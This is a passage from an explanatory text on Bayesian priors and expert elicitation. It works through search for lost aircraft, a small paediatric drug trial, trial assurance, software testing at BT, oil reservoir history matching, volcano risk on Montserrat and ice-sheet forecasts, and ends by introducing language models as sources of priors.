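If a residual map covers only the places that the model allows, its probabilities still add up to 1 after every failed search, so there is always a most probable place to look next, even if the model is wrong. Analysts must give some probability to the model being wrong before the search starts, as with the chance that the freighter lay outside all three cells.

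Suppose a search team begins with a 0.90 probability that its model's main assumptions hold. If they hold, each search has a 0.7 chance of finding the wreck. If not, the wreck could be almost anywhere, and the chance is only 0.1. A failed search is then three times as probable if the assumptions are wrong (0.9 against 0.3). The probability that they hold falls to 0.75 after one failure, 0.50 after two and 0.25 after three. These figures are invented, but they show why a team should not treat a third failure like the first. If the model had given the first search only a 0.5 chance of success, its failure would have lowered the probability only to 0.83.

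The assumed descent distribution affects what can be concluded from the search that ended in 2017 without finding the wreck. Under the wide distribution of Davey and colleagues, the searchers could easily have missed the wreck even if the flight model was right, because a quarter of the probability lay farther from the arc than they searched. The 2016 review, however, judged that the aircraft had most probably come down within about 25 nautical miles of the arc. If so, the ships searched far enough from the arc, and their failure is stronger evidence that they searched the wrong part of it or that some other assumption is false.

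The failed searches for MH370 do not show which assumption is wrong. Davey and colleagues list the candidates, including the radar track, the size of the measurement errors, the autopilot modes, the range of speeds and the descent. A failed search should reduce confidence most in assumptions that were doubtful beforehand and that, if false, would put the wreck outside the searched area. The known flights tested the satellite measurements fairly well but not the descent, so a long glide deserves more weight now than in 2014. This requires a separate scenario for a controlled glide, with its own map. For flight 447, the false assumption turned out to be about two beacons, and the analysts could test it by drawing another map without them.

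### Counting only the successes

The 2014 paper on flight 447 supports the Bayesian approach by citing the successful searches for the *Scorpion* and the *Central America*. The team's earlier paper also lists, among Metron's previous work, the search for Steve Fossett, an adventurer whose light aircraft vanished after taking off in Nevada in 2007. A hiker found Fossett's identity cards the following year, and they led searchers to the wreck. Leaving that case out of a list of successes is reasonable, but readers who see only such lists will get too favourable an impression of the method.

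Luck alone could produce as many successes as the four famous ones, Palomares, the *Scorpion*, the *Central America* and flight 447. If a worthless map marks a third of the search area as highly probable, the object will be in that third about one time in three, so twelve such maps would produce about four successes. The real maps were almost certainly better, since they used real evidence, but we can't tell from a list of successes how much better.

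Maps published before anyone knows the outcome are more informative. The BEA put Metron's report on its website on 20 January 2011, more than two months before searchers found the Air France wreck, and Davey and colleagues published their MH370 map while ships were still searching. So far, the first search has succeeded and the second has failed. Metron also had two chances to be right, because it had drawn one map that included the beacon search and one that left it out, and the wreck's position fitted the second better.

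When someone finds the object, the analysts could report how much of the map's probability lay in places it rated as more likely than the true location, and do the same for a simple rule such as searching outwards from the last known position. Across many searches, this would show whether the maps are well calibrated and whether they do better than the simple rule. But it would leave out some of the worst maps, because an object that nobody finds has no known position to compare with the map.

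## Clinical trials with few patients

Doctors who treat very rare diseases see only a few new cases each year, so they have little evidence to work with. Polyarteritis nodosa (PAN), an inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million. Almost every patient dies without treatment, and about 4 per cent of children die even with drugs that strongly suppress the immune system. MYPAN, led from University College London, was the first randomised trial in children with PAN. Its organisers published the questions they asked experts, the resulting prior and the outcome, so readers can follow the whole analysis.

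### Too few children for an ordinary trial

The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, works well but can cause infertility and cancer. Mycophenolate mofetil is less toxic and probably almost as effective. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) explain in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* that doctors would prefer mycophenolate unless its six-month remission rate was more than 10 percentage points below that of cyclophosphamide. A trial that tests whether mycophenolate is within this margin is called a non-inferiority trial.

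If both drugs achieve remission in 70 per cent of children, a conventional trial needs 513 children on each drug to have a 90 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority. The organisers hoped to recruit about 14 children a year, so recruitment would take about 73 years. They planned for 40 children over four years instead. With 20 children on each drug, the standard error of the difference between the remission rates is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the trial's 10-point non-inferiority margin.

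A prior cannot make up for having too few children in a trial. It lets the doctors start from what they already believe and report how far a small trial changes it, instead of reporting only that the trial was too small to reach significance. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, call the approach "a last resort", for use only when a satisfactory number of patients cannot be recruited. They say that if a reliable answer needs hundreds of patients, no analysis of 40 will be as reliable.

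### Four questions for fifteen doctors

Fifteen specialists from across Europe and Turkey met for two days. Each had treated, on average, at least one child with PAN every two years. They practised by guessing what share of the 60 wooden blocks in a jar were pink, then watched their distributions change as volunteers drew samples of five. Each then answered four questions about children with PAN:

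1. What is the six-month remission rate on cyclophosphamide?
2. What rate are you 75 per cent sure that the true rate exceeds?
3. What is the chance that the rate is higher on mycophenolate?
4. What is the chance that the rate is higher on cyclophosphamide by more than 10 percentage points?

Two more questions, about the remission rate on mycophenolate, helped the facilitators spot inconsistent answers. The experts disagreed considerably. One gave mycophenolate a 63 per cent chance of being better and a 5 per cent chance of being worse by more than 10 points, while another put these chances at 10 and 50 per cent. After a long discussion and a night to think it over, the group agreed on 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.30.

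The first two answers determine a Beta(3.6, 2.1) distribution for the rate on cyclophosphamide, which peaks at 0.70 and has a quarter of its probability below 0.50. The other two determine a distribution for the log odds ratio,

L = ln[p_M/(1 − p_M)] − ln[p_C/(1 − p_C)]

where p_M and p_C are the remission rates on mycophenolate and cyclophosphamide. L is zero if the drugs are equally good and negative if mycophenolate is worse. The analysts gave it a normal distribution with mean −0.26 and standard deviation 0.5. The chance that L is above zero is then 0.30, which matches the third answer, and the fourth answer determines the standard deviation. If the rate on cyclophosphamide is 70 per cent, the middle of this distribution corresponds to about 64 per cent on mycophenolate.

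The experts were much surer of the comparison than of the rates. Their opinion about cyclophosphamide was equivalent to data from only five patients, but their opinion about L was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug. They were even surer about L at first, but the facilitators persuaded them to express less certainty by translating their opinion into a number of patients.

### Evidence from a related disease

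The organisers also had unpublished results from MYCYC, a trial that compared the same drugs in 140 patients with a related blood-vessel disease. All but eight were adults. On the second day, before revealing the results, the facilitators asked the experts how similar remission rates were likely to be in the MYCYC patients and in children with PAN. For cyclophosphamide, the experts gave a 0.55 chance that the rate was higher in the MYCYC patients, and a 0.25 chance that it was more than 10 percentage points higher in the children.

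The analysts turned these answers into a distribution for the difference between the two groups. The wider that distribution, the less the MYCYC results counted. The results from 70 patients on each drug added as much information as 12 patients would to the opinion about cyclophosphamide, and as much as 9 patients on each drug would to the comparison between the drugs. If the experts had raised both of their 0.25 answers to 0.45 and otherwise been neutral, the MYCYC results would have added almost nothing. A power prior also discounts past data, but doctors can more easily discuss whether two diseases respond alike than what exponent to use.

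Because the results were still secret, the experts could not have used them in their first answers, so the analysis did not count them twice. But the experts saw preliminary remission rates of 74 per cent on cyclophosphamide and 73 per cent on mycophenolate, while the published MYCYC rates were 61 and 67 per cent. By a rough calculation, using the final figure would have lowered the mean of the prior for cyclophosphamide from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Only two of the eight children in MYCYC met its main criterion for remission, although eight is too few to draw conclusions from.

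### What eleven children added

MYPAN recruited 11 of its planned 40 children. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *An Open Label Randomised Controlled Trial of Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide* (2021) shows that the first child joined in March 2015 and the last in June 2018, and that eight hospitals recruited nobody. *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa*, by Brogan and colleagues, reports that four of the six children on mycophenolate and four of the five on cyclophosphamide went into remission within six months.

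| Stage | Cyclophosphamide: most likely rate (90 per cent interval) | Mycophenolate: most likely rate (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.70 (0.30 to 0.91) | 0.65 (0.21 to 0.90) |
| After the MYCYC results | 0.74 (0.51 to 0.86) | 0.71 (0.45 to 0.85) |
| After 11 children | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.86) | 0.71 (0.51 to 0.83) |

Brogan and colleagues conclude that the results and prior opinion together indicate similar remission rates on the two drugs. This conclusion comes mostly from the prior, because the experts already thought the rates were similar and their opinion about the comparison was equivalent to data from 48 patients on each drug. The posterior for the odds ratio has a 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 1.88. If 75 per cent of children go into remission on cyclophosphamide, that interval corresponds to remission rates of about 50 to 85 per cent on mycophenolate.

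Before the trial, the experts gave mycophenolate a 0.77 probability of being non-inferior. Mycophenolate did slightly worse in the trial, which lowered the probability to about 0.7, by a rough calculation from the published interval. With flat priors for both rates, the data from the 11 children would give a probability of about one half. A doctor who trusts the experts has some reason to choose the less toxic drug, but MYPAN did little to strengthen the case on remission. Children on mycophenolate reported a better quality of life and reached remission sooner, after a median of 7.1 weeks instead of 17.6, but two had serious infections probably linked to the drug.

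Even with all 40 children, the prior would have had a large influence. Hampson and colleagues considered recommending mycophenolate if its posterior probability of being non-inferior exceeded 0.8. If the true rates were 60 per cent on mycophenolate and 70 per cent on cyclophosphamide, this rule would recommend mycophenolate 29 per cent of the time, whereas a conventional trial would allow this 2.5 per cent of the time.

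Using the experts' first prior, they also found that a trial giving all 40 children cyclophosphamide would have a 0.14 chance of recommending mycophenolate if mycophenolate was truly non-inferior. This can happen because the prior is about the odds ratio between the two drugs. If nearly every child recovered on cyclophosphamide, the same odds ratio would mean a smaller percentage-point gap between the recovery rates, and the trial would recommend mycophenolate.

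### The chance that a trial succeeds

Researchers can also use an elicited prior to decide whether to run a trial at all. Ordinary power is the probability that a trial succeeds if the drug has a particular effect. Assurance is the probability that it succeeds, averaged over the prior for the effect:

assurance = Σ P(success | effect) × P(effect)

Suppose a company is testing a drug for high blood pressure against a placebo, and readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 units. With 85 patients in each group, the trial has 90 per cent power if the drug lowers pressure by 5 units. Success means a statistically significant result in a one-sided test at 2.5 per cent. The company's experts expect an average effect of 5, but they give a probability of 0.25 to no effect, 0.50 to an effect of 5 and 0.25 to an effect of 10. The trial succeeds with probability 0.025, 0.90 and almost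 1 in these three cases, so

assurance = 0.25 × 0.025 + 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.71

| Patients in each group | Power if the effect is 5 | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 170 | over 0.99 | 0.75 |

Doubling the trial from 85 to 170 patients per group nearly guarantees success if the effect is 5, but raises the assurance by less than 0.05. No trial of this drug, however large, can have an assurance above about 0.76, because the drug may not work. If success would be worth 60 million to the company, the larger trial adds about 2.8 million to the expected return, so it is worth running only if the extra patients cost less than that.

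Drug companies use such figures when they choose which trials to fund. Nigel Dallow and colleagues describe how GSK elicits priors with a version of SHELF and calculates the assurance of the next study at major decision points in a drug's development. The Novartis work on the asthma drug fevipiprant, in which experts judged two linked effects, had a similar purpose.

Hampson and colleagues calculated a related figure for MYPAN, which they call Bayesian prior power. It is the probability of recommending mycophenolate, averaged over only the cases in which the drug is non-inferior. With 40 children and the final prior, it was 0.62.

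### How often trials use elicitation

Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, searched for publications that elicited a distribution from experts for a treatment's effect, or for how far to rely on earlier data. They found only 41 published between 1996 and October 2024, 14 of them on rare diseases. The count is too low because they could freely access only 251 of the 366 search results and excluded work on whether to continue developing a drug, where companies use assurance most.

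Over half of the 41 publications used some version of SHELF. Twelve of the 14 on rare diseases reported training their experts, compared with 10 of the other 27. Seventeen pooled the experts' distributions by formula, usually with equal weights, and 12 had the experts agree on one through discussion, which was the more common choice for rare diseases. Morgan and colleagues expected rare diseases to need special methods, since each expert has seen few patients and their opinions may differ widely, but found no such methods. They also criticise the reporting, because few researchers explained how many experts they had consulted or why, and only one publication reported comparing several curves, although SHELF recommends it.

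Some groups have copied the MYPAN meeting. *Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases* describes a meeting in London in July 2016 that followed the MYPAN agenda to prepare for a possible trial of two drugs, pamidronate and adalimumab, in children with a rare inflammatory bone disease. The experts' evidence included two reviews of past cases, covering 11 children treated with pamidronate and 11 treated with drugs of the same type as adalimumab. A careful procedure can stop experts from overstating what they know, but it cannot tell them which drug works better when there is so little evidence.

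### Elicited effects and later results

There is little evidence on whether elicited treatment effects are accurate. Morgan and colleagues studied how researchers ran their elicitations, not how accurate the answers were. They cite a 2013 comment that the trial literature gives little insight into how reliable such beliefs are. Experts' judgements about fevipiprant agreed well with the later trials, but this is evidence from only one drug.

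MYPAN is a weak test of its experts' predictions because it had so few patients. The experts expected remission rates of 74 per cent on cyclophosphamide and 71 per cent on mycophenolate, and the trial observed 80 and 67 per cent. But the mycophenolate figure comes from only six children, four of whom went into remission. If the true rate were only 45 per cent, at least four of six would still go into remission about a quarter of the time.

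MYCYC is a better check on whether the experts were too optimistic about the new drug, although it concerned a different disease. Before seeing its results, they gave mycophenolate only a 0.30 chance of being better than cyclophosphamide in children with PAN. The two drugs did about equally well in the MYCYC figures shown to the experts, and mycophenolate was 6 percentage points ahead in the published ones. So these experts were, if anything, slightly pessimistic about the new drug. The people who planned MYCYC overestimated cyclophosphamide. To calculate how many patients they needed, they assumed that 85 per cent of those on cyclophosphamide would reach remission, but 61 per cent did.

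Neither case shows how optimistic a drug company's experts would be, and optimism has a large effect on assurance. Suppose the experts in the blood pressure example should have given a probability of 0.5 to no effect, 0.4 to an effect of 5 and 0.1 to an effect of 10. The assurance of the trial with 85 patients in each group would then be 0.47 instead of 0.71. A company that funds the drugs with the highest assurance will also tend to pick those its experts have overrated most. It could measure its experts' optimism by comparing the assurances it calculated for past trials with the proportion of those trials that succeeded.

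### What regulators accept

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which covers trials whose main analysis is Bayesian. When announcing it, the FDA said that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children. Comments were due by 13 March (BioPharm International, 2026), and Penn still described the document as a draft in October. Its recommendations will not be binding even when it is final.

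The draft asks companies to define success in advance, usually as a high enough posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. It describes two main ways of setting that probability. One is to choose it so that the trial would wrongly declare an ineffective drug successful no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. For a trial like MYPAN, this would largely defeat the purpose of the prior, because the trial would need stronger data to offset the support the prior gave the drug. The other way is to treat the posterior probability as the actual probability that the drug works, and decide whether the remaining chance that it does not is small enough. The FDA says this can be appropriate if the prior is "an accurate summary of the state of belief based on existing information".

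That wording leaves room for expert judgement, but none of the draft's examples of past uses has a prior elicited from experts. Most rely on data from other trials or patients. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. Supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs used adult results to help assess the drugs in children, after reviewers judged the disease similar enough in both groups.

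Companies that want to use outside information must justify its relevance and how heavily they rely on it. They should also simulate what would happen if the trial's data conflicted with the prior, including the case where the drug has no effect. The FDA adds that it can help to decide how to borrow from earlier trials before seeing their results, as the MYPAN experts did. Asking experts how relevant earlier data are may therefore be easier to defend to a regulator than asking them how well the drug works. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, says the agency allows Bayesian methods, but the central message is that companies must justify their designs.

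People who work on rare diseases have also asked the FDA for more flexibility. According to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*, a few commenters on the agency's statistical approach to rare disease trials wanted it to reconsider its focus on randomised trials.

### When the sponsor chooses the experts

A company that sponsors a trial would profit from a favourable prior, and declarations of interest do not remove the resulting bias. Bias can also come from how experts are recruited. The MYPAN sponsor was a university, but the experts had volunteered, and Hampson and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may not represent the doctors who did not take part.

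The most useful safeguard is to use one prior to plan a trial and a separate one to analyse its results. The FDA calls these the design prior and the analysis prior. Too much optimism in the design prior may lead a company to pay for a trial that fails, while in the analysis prior it may lead to patients receiving a drug that does not work. A company can therefore calculate assurance from its own experts' opinions but analyse the trial with a flat or sceptical prior. The FDA also advises trying pessimistic design priors, and suggests that a sceptical analysis prior may suit a drug if closely related drugs have failed.

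But in a disease as rare as PAN, a flat prior leaves doctors with very little information, so the analysis may need an elicited prior. The organisers can limit its influence, for example by requiring that it carry no more information than the patients the trial will recruit. The MYPAN prior would have failed this test, because the opinion about the comparison was equivalent to data from 48 patients on each drug and the plan was to recruit 20. With a robust mixture, the experts' opinion would also lose influence if the results clearly contradicted it, although results from 11 children are rarely clear enough to do so.

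Hampson and colleagues suggest another check, which they did not use at the MYPAN meeting. Before the trial, the analyst finds the worst result that would still lead to a recommendation for the new drug and asks the experts whether they would be happy to recommend it on that evidence. If they would not, their prior is too favourable and they should revise it.

A second panel of independent experts could show how much the prior depends on who was invited. Morgan and colleagues found that only a minority of studies had considered this, because it takes too much time and money, especially when few people know the disease. The MYPAN organisers contacted four medical societies and 81 clinics but heard from only 25 eligible doctors, 15 of whom could attend, which left too few for a second panel of the same size.

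## Engineering and natural hazards

Engineers, like doctors who treat rare diseases, can have very little data. Well-made software fails too rarely for testers to learn much from its failures, and people who live beside a volcano need to know the risk before there have been enough deadly eruptions to estimate it from. Specialists usually have opinions about where the danger lies, and in a few cases researchers have checked whether those opinions helped.

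### Choosing software tests at BT

In the late 1990s the telecommunications company BT had to decide which tests to run on new database software before releasing it. Wooff, Goldstein and Coolen (2002), in *Bayesian Graphical Models for Software Testing*, described a method they had developed with BT's testers. In *On some statistical aspects of software testing and reliability*, Coolen recalls that deciding what to model took a long time. BT no longer had detailed knowledge of the core code, and the testers did not think in terms of the number of faults. The statisticians therefore modelled the testers' beliefs about which inputs behave alike and where errors come from.

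*Bayesian Graphical Models for High Complexity Testing* (Wooff, Goldstein and Coolen, 2017) explains the model using software that processes credit card numbers. A number can be long or short and start with zero or another digit, which makes four groups of inputs. The tester regards inputs in the same group as exchangeable. A failure on a long number starting with zero could come from a general problem with long numbers, a general problem with leading zeros, or a problem specific to the combination. A Bayesian network links these causes to the tests, so a pass in one group also makes faults in related groups less likely.

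In an invented example, each of the four general problems has a probability of 0.05 and each of the four combination problems has a probability of 0.01. Assuming that the problems are independent and that one test of a group reveals any fault affecting it, the probability of at least one fault is 0.22. If a long number with a leading zero and a short number without one both pass, the probability falls to 0.02, because the two tests cover all four general problems. If the two numbers that pass are instead both long, one with a leading zero and one without, it falls only to 0.07, because short numbers remain untested.

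A computer can compare a huge number of test suites this way. For each suite it needs only the probability that a fault remains if every test passes, since the team will fix any fault that the tests reveal.

BT's main project was a large update with 168 groups of inputs in 54 separate networks. The tester ranked the groups by how likely they were to be faulty and judged the overall reliability, and the statisticians chose probabilities to match. The team had planned 233 tests. According to the model, the best 11 would reduce the probability of a remaining fault by about 95 per cent, and 66 would add nothing if the others passed. The plan had left one area untested, and one extra test reduced the remaining probability by about 57 per cent. Goldstein reports that 8 computer-designed tests together did better than all 233.

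In a smaller project, BT wanted to renumber every record in a database, using software it would run only once. The tester's 20 planned tests would have reduced the probability of a remaining fault from 0.80 to 0.21. Six computer-designed tests covered everything in the model, including an area the tester had missed.

All these results depend on the testers' beliefs. If the combination problems in the credit card example have a probability of 0.10 each, the two best tests leave a 0.19 probability of a fault instead of 0.02. The supposedly redundant tests might then find the fault, and Wooff and colleagues accept that such tests are useful for checking the model. A fairer comparison would run both suites on the same software and count the faults each found. The method's developers, whose work BT largely funded, instead report calculated probabilities and the testers' agreement that the new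 tests made sense.

The discovery of missing tests is the most convincing evidence of a benefit. In the smaller project, the tester noticed the gap while describing the software for the model, before the computer had designed any tests, so a careful checklist might have revealed it too.

Coolen wrote in 2012 that practitioners were right to be sceptical of most published statistical methods for software, because many of the assumptions behind them are unrealistic. The close collaboration Coolen recommends is expensive and may be feasible only for large projects, especially those with safety or security risks.

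### When every test passes

Before releasing software, testers hope for a final run of tests with no failures. With a flat prior for the failure probability θ, n passes in a row give a Beta(1, n+1) posterior, and the probability that θ is below some limit p is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

To be 95 per cent sure that the software fails on fewer than one input in 10,000, the testers therefore need about 30,000 passes in a row. If their prior opinion is equivalent to 20,000 passes, they need only 10,000 more. But if they are wrong and the software fails on one input in 5,000, it would pass 10,000 tests in a row with a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.002 for 30,000 tests. Relying on prior opinion therefore also makes it harder to detect that the opinion is wrong.

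This calculation treats all inputs as exchangeable. Coolen describes two extremes. If the software handles either every input correctly or none, one test is enough. If the result for one input gives no information about the others, the testers must test every input. Most software is somewhere in between, and the testers have to judge where.

They also have to decide how to divide the tests. In Coolen's example, 99 per cent of the inputs in use come from group A and 1 per cent from group B, and there is time for 100 tests. With flat priors, if every test passes, 99 tests of A and one of B give an expected failure rate in use of 1.31 per cent. Testing A 92 times and B eight times lowers it to 1.15 per cent, because the first few tests of B remove a lot of uncertainty.

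The same calculation applies to a buyer who inspects a sample from a large batch of goods. With a flat prior, the buyer must inspect 58 items and find no defects to be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 5 per cent of the batch is defective. With a Beta(1,30) prior, 29 items without a defect are enough. Hicks, Colson and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling*, review ways of obtaining such priors from experts. Their sample question concerns a manufacturer moving production to a new factory, where the old defect rate may no longer apply. They also warn that test questions for scoring the experts can be hard to find, because people who know the field may already know the answers.

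### Emulating an oil reservoir

Oil companies plan production with computer simulators that calculate how oil, water and gas move through rock. Engineers can't measure the rock everywhere, so they look for inputs that make the simulator reproduce the field's past production, a process called history matching. A single run can take hours, so they can try only a few of the possible input combinations.

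An emulator is a fast statistical stand-in for a slow simulator. For any set of inputs x, it estimates the simulator's output and how far off the estimate might be. Cumming and Goldstein (2010), in *Bayes Linear Uncertainty Analysis for Oil Reservoirs Based on Multiscale Computer Experiments*, use the form

f(x) = β₁g₁(x) + … + βₖgₖ(x) + u(x)

where the g's are simple functions of the inputs, such as the rock's porosity and its square, and the β's are unknown coefficients. The last term, u(x), is whatever the simple functions miss, and the analysts assume that it is similar for similar inputs. They start with prior means and variances for these quantities and update them after each simulator run by Bayes linear methods.

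The emulator then helps to rule out inputs. If z is the recorded production, the implausibility of x is

(E[f(x)] − z)² / (V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

where V₁ is the variance of the emulator's error, V₂ of the simulator's own error even with the best possible inputs, and V₃ of the measurement error. Suppose the record is 1,000 barrels a day, the emulator predicts 1,300, and the three standard deviations are 60, 70 and 50. The implausibility is 90,000/11,000, or 8.2. If the analysts reject anything above 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, they must keep x for now. If more simulator runs nearby reduce the emulator's standard deviation to 10 and its prediction stays the same, the implausibility rises to 12 and they can reject x. V₂ is the hardest of the three to judge, because it describes how a model differs from rock that nobody can see.

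Cumming and Goldstein tested the method on a simulator of Gullfaks, an oil field in the North Sea. One run took between one and a half and three hours, so they made a coarser version that took a minute or two. They ran the coarse version 1,000 times and used the results as prior information about the full simulator, which they ran only 20 times. They judged that the production records were accurate to about 10 per cent and that the simulator's error had twice the variance of the measurement error. Only low values of porosity fitted the records, and 262 of the 1,000 coarse runs fell in the remaining range.

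They then forecast oil production at three wells, one year beyond the data they had matched. The ranges in the table extend two standard deviations either side of the forecast.

| Well | Forecast before using the well's records | Forecast after using them | Recorded production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3H | 170 ± 63 | 170 ± 39 | 190 |
| B1 | 1,027 ± 595 | 1,207 ± 349 | 1,599 |
| B5 | 69 ± 270 | 300 ± 167 | 227 |

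The records improved the forecasts for B1 and B5 and narrowed all three ranges. B1 produced slightly more than 1,556, the top of its new range, but the difference was within measurement error. Three wells are too few to show whether the ranges are reliable, and the analysts already had the later production figures when they made the forecasts, although they did not use them.

Goldstein describes a greater success in a field with 650 wells, modelled with more than a million grid cells. The best earlier match had taken one person a year. The Durham method started from scratch and, in 32 runs of four hours each, found a match that was four times as good by the oil company's measure. Goldstein helped to develop the method, and the figures came from Energy SciTech, the partner that sold it as software called ENABLE. They cover only one field, which the seller reported as a success.

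Durham University's *Emulation and History Matching in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports that the software has annual sales of about $2.3 million and more than 16 major oil companies as users. The university earns royalties on those sales, according to its *History matching and uncertainty assessment in the oil and gas industry*. Oil IT Journal reported that the German company RWE used the software's results for a gas field when making decisions and estimating reserves. But a faster match is not necessarily a better forecast, because descriptions of the rock that reproduce the same past can predict different futures.

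### How good are oil forecasts?

Companies can check a production forecast within a few years. In *Production Forecasting*, Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues compared companies' forecasts with what their fields later produced. The companies had given these forecasts to the Norwegian authorities when they decided to develop the fields. For 32 fields, the researchers could analyse the forecast ranges over the first four years. If the companies' 80 per cent ranges had been well calibrated, about 26 would have contained the actual production, but only 10 did. In 27 fields, production was below the median forecast. If forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, the chance of 27 or more fields falling below the median would be about one in 18,000.

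The ranges may look narrower than the companies intended, because Bratvold and colleagues added up the variances of the yearly forecasts. That treats the errors in different years as independent, but a field that produces less than forecast in its first year will often do so again in its second. This affects the count of 10 much more than the evidence of optimism.

These companies were forecasting before production began, so they had no history to match, and the study does not compare companies that used emulators with those that did not. But Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts had not improved since the mid-1990s, although the industry's methods for modelling uncertainty had become much more sophisticated, so more elaborate modelling is not enough to improve them.

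In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold recommends a simpler remedy, reference class forecasting, which corrects a new forecast using the errors in similar past forecasts. For oil production, that means lowering the expected output in a field's early years and widening the forecast range. An emulator that forecasts no better than this correction may still save engineers' time.

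### Evacuation zones on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 and destroyed the main town, Plymouth. In June 1997 a fast-moving flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the area officials had closed. The island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Officials repeatedly had to decide where to draw the boundary of the closed area.

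In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated many people for a major eruption that never came, and the scientists advising them faced severe public criticism. *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* (2013) reports that a panel in 2007 re-examined the crisis and judged that the warning signs were generally weak evidence of what was happening inside the volcano. Aspinall's *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* uses crises in the Eastern Caribbean to explain why volcanologists needed a more formal way to give advice.

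On Montserrat, a panel of scientists began assessing the risk from the island's volcano in December 1997, later meeting about every six months. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) describe the panel's method in *Risk assessment case history*. The members reviewed the local observatory's data and computer models of the hazards, then estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios over the next year, such as a large collapse of the growing lava dome. Analysts combined the estimates using Cooke's scoring method. A computer then simulated possible years using census data on where people lived. The simulations gave the yearly risk of death for residents of each area, such as one in 1,000, and the probability that at least 10 islanders, or any other number, would die. In 2003 the panel calculated how much the risk would fall if officials extended the closed area.

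The panel later checked 110 of its forecasts with the Brier score, which is (p − x)² for a forecast p, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The skill score compares this with a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (panel's score / baseline's score)

Of the 75 forecasts about events that could have killed people, 83 per cent had positive skill, meaning that the panel did better than an "uninformed" baseline.

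How impressive this is depends on the baseline. If the baseline gives every event a probability of one half, and the panel gives 0.2 to a dome collapse that does not happen, the panel scores 0.04 and the baseline 0.25, for a skill of 0.84. But anyone who always said 0.2 would have done equally well, and would beat this baseline whenever a disaster did not occur. A harder test would use the volcano's past rate of such events as the baseline.

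The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and Aspinall and Wadge's account. They say that several flows travelled towards populated areas and could easily have caused deaths if officials had not restricted access in response to the risk advice. Yet they can directly link few, if any, boundary changes to specific advice from the panel. The observatory gave the daily advice, and officials did not tell the panel the reasons for their decisions. Officials also had no agreed level of acceptable risk, so a probability of one in 1,000 did not settle whether to evacuate. The panel probably helped, but an ordinary committee might have recommended the same boundaries.

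### Ice sheets and sea walls

The Montserrat panel could check its forecasts within a year, but planners have to build sea defences long before anyone can check a forecast for 2100. A major uncertainty is how much water the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to the sea, because ice models differ on whether warming could make parts of Antarctica collapse quickly.

In 2018 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Aspinall and Cooke, questioned 22 ice specialists and combined their answers by Cooke's method. For warming of 2°C, the panel's median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise the sea by 26 centimetres by 2100, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 81 centimetres. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 centimetres. After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, the researchers estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that the total rise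 would exceed two metres in the hotter case. They concluded that planners should consider such a rise.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, kept these figures out of its main projections in 2021. The main projections gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC used the elicitation in a separate "low confidence" projection, together with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. It warned that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

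The argument for separating the two is that nobody has observed a collapse on this scale, so good scores on Cooke's test questions are weak evidence of which experts are right about it. However, a planner who sees only the likely range cannot weigh a small chance of disaster.

Suppose that building a barrier for a two-metre rise instead of one metre costs an extra 30 million, and that a two-metre rise would otherwise cause a billion in damage. If smaller rises make no difference to the choice, the higher barrier is worth building when the probability of two metres exceeds 0.03. The panel's figures for 5°C of warming put the probability above that threshold. But if 5°C has only a one-in-ten chance, and two metres is almost impossible otherwise, the probability falls to roughly 0.005 and the planner should build the lower barrier. The choice then depends as much on future emissions as on the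 ice. If the foundations were strong enough to take a higher wall later, the planner could wait for better evidence, including how well the ice panel's forecasts for 2050 match what the ice has done by then.

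## Language models as a source of priors

A panel like the one that judged the ice sheets takes months to organise, and some fields have too few specialists to fill one. Researchers have therefore tried to get priors from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text, including many scientific papers. An answer takes seconds and costs very little. But a personal probability belongs to a person, so a model's answer becomes a prior only when somebody adopts it. Like the manager who treats the engineer's and the mechanic's opinions as data, that person needs to know how such answers have compared with the truth in the past.

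### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a prior from a language model is to describe the problem and ask for a distribution's parameters, such as the a and b of a Beta distribution for the seals. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) did this for regressions, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of features. They asked the model for a mean and a standard deviation for each feature's weight, repeated the request in 100 different wordings, and combined the 100 normal curves into a mixture. An expert can add knowledge to the request in plain words, for instance that people with a urinary infection wake more often at night, and the priors shift accordingly.

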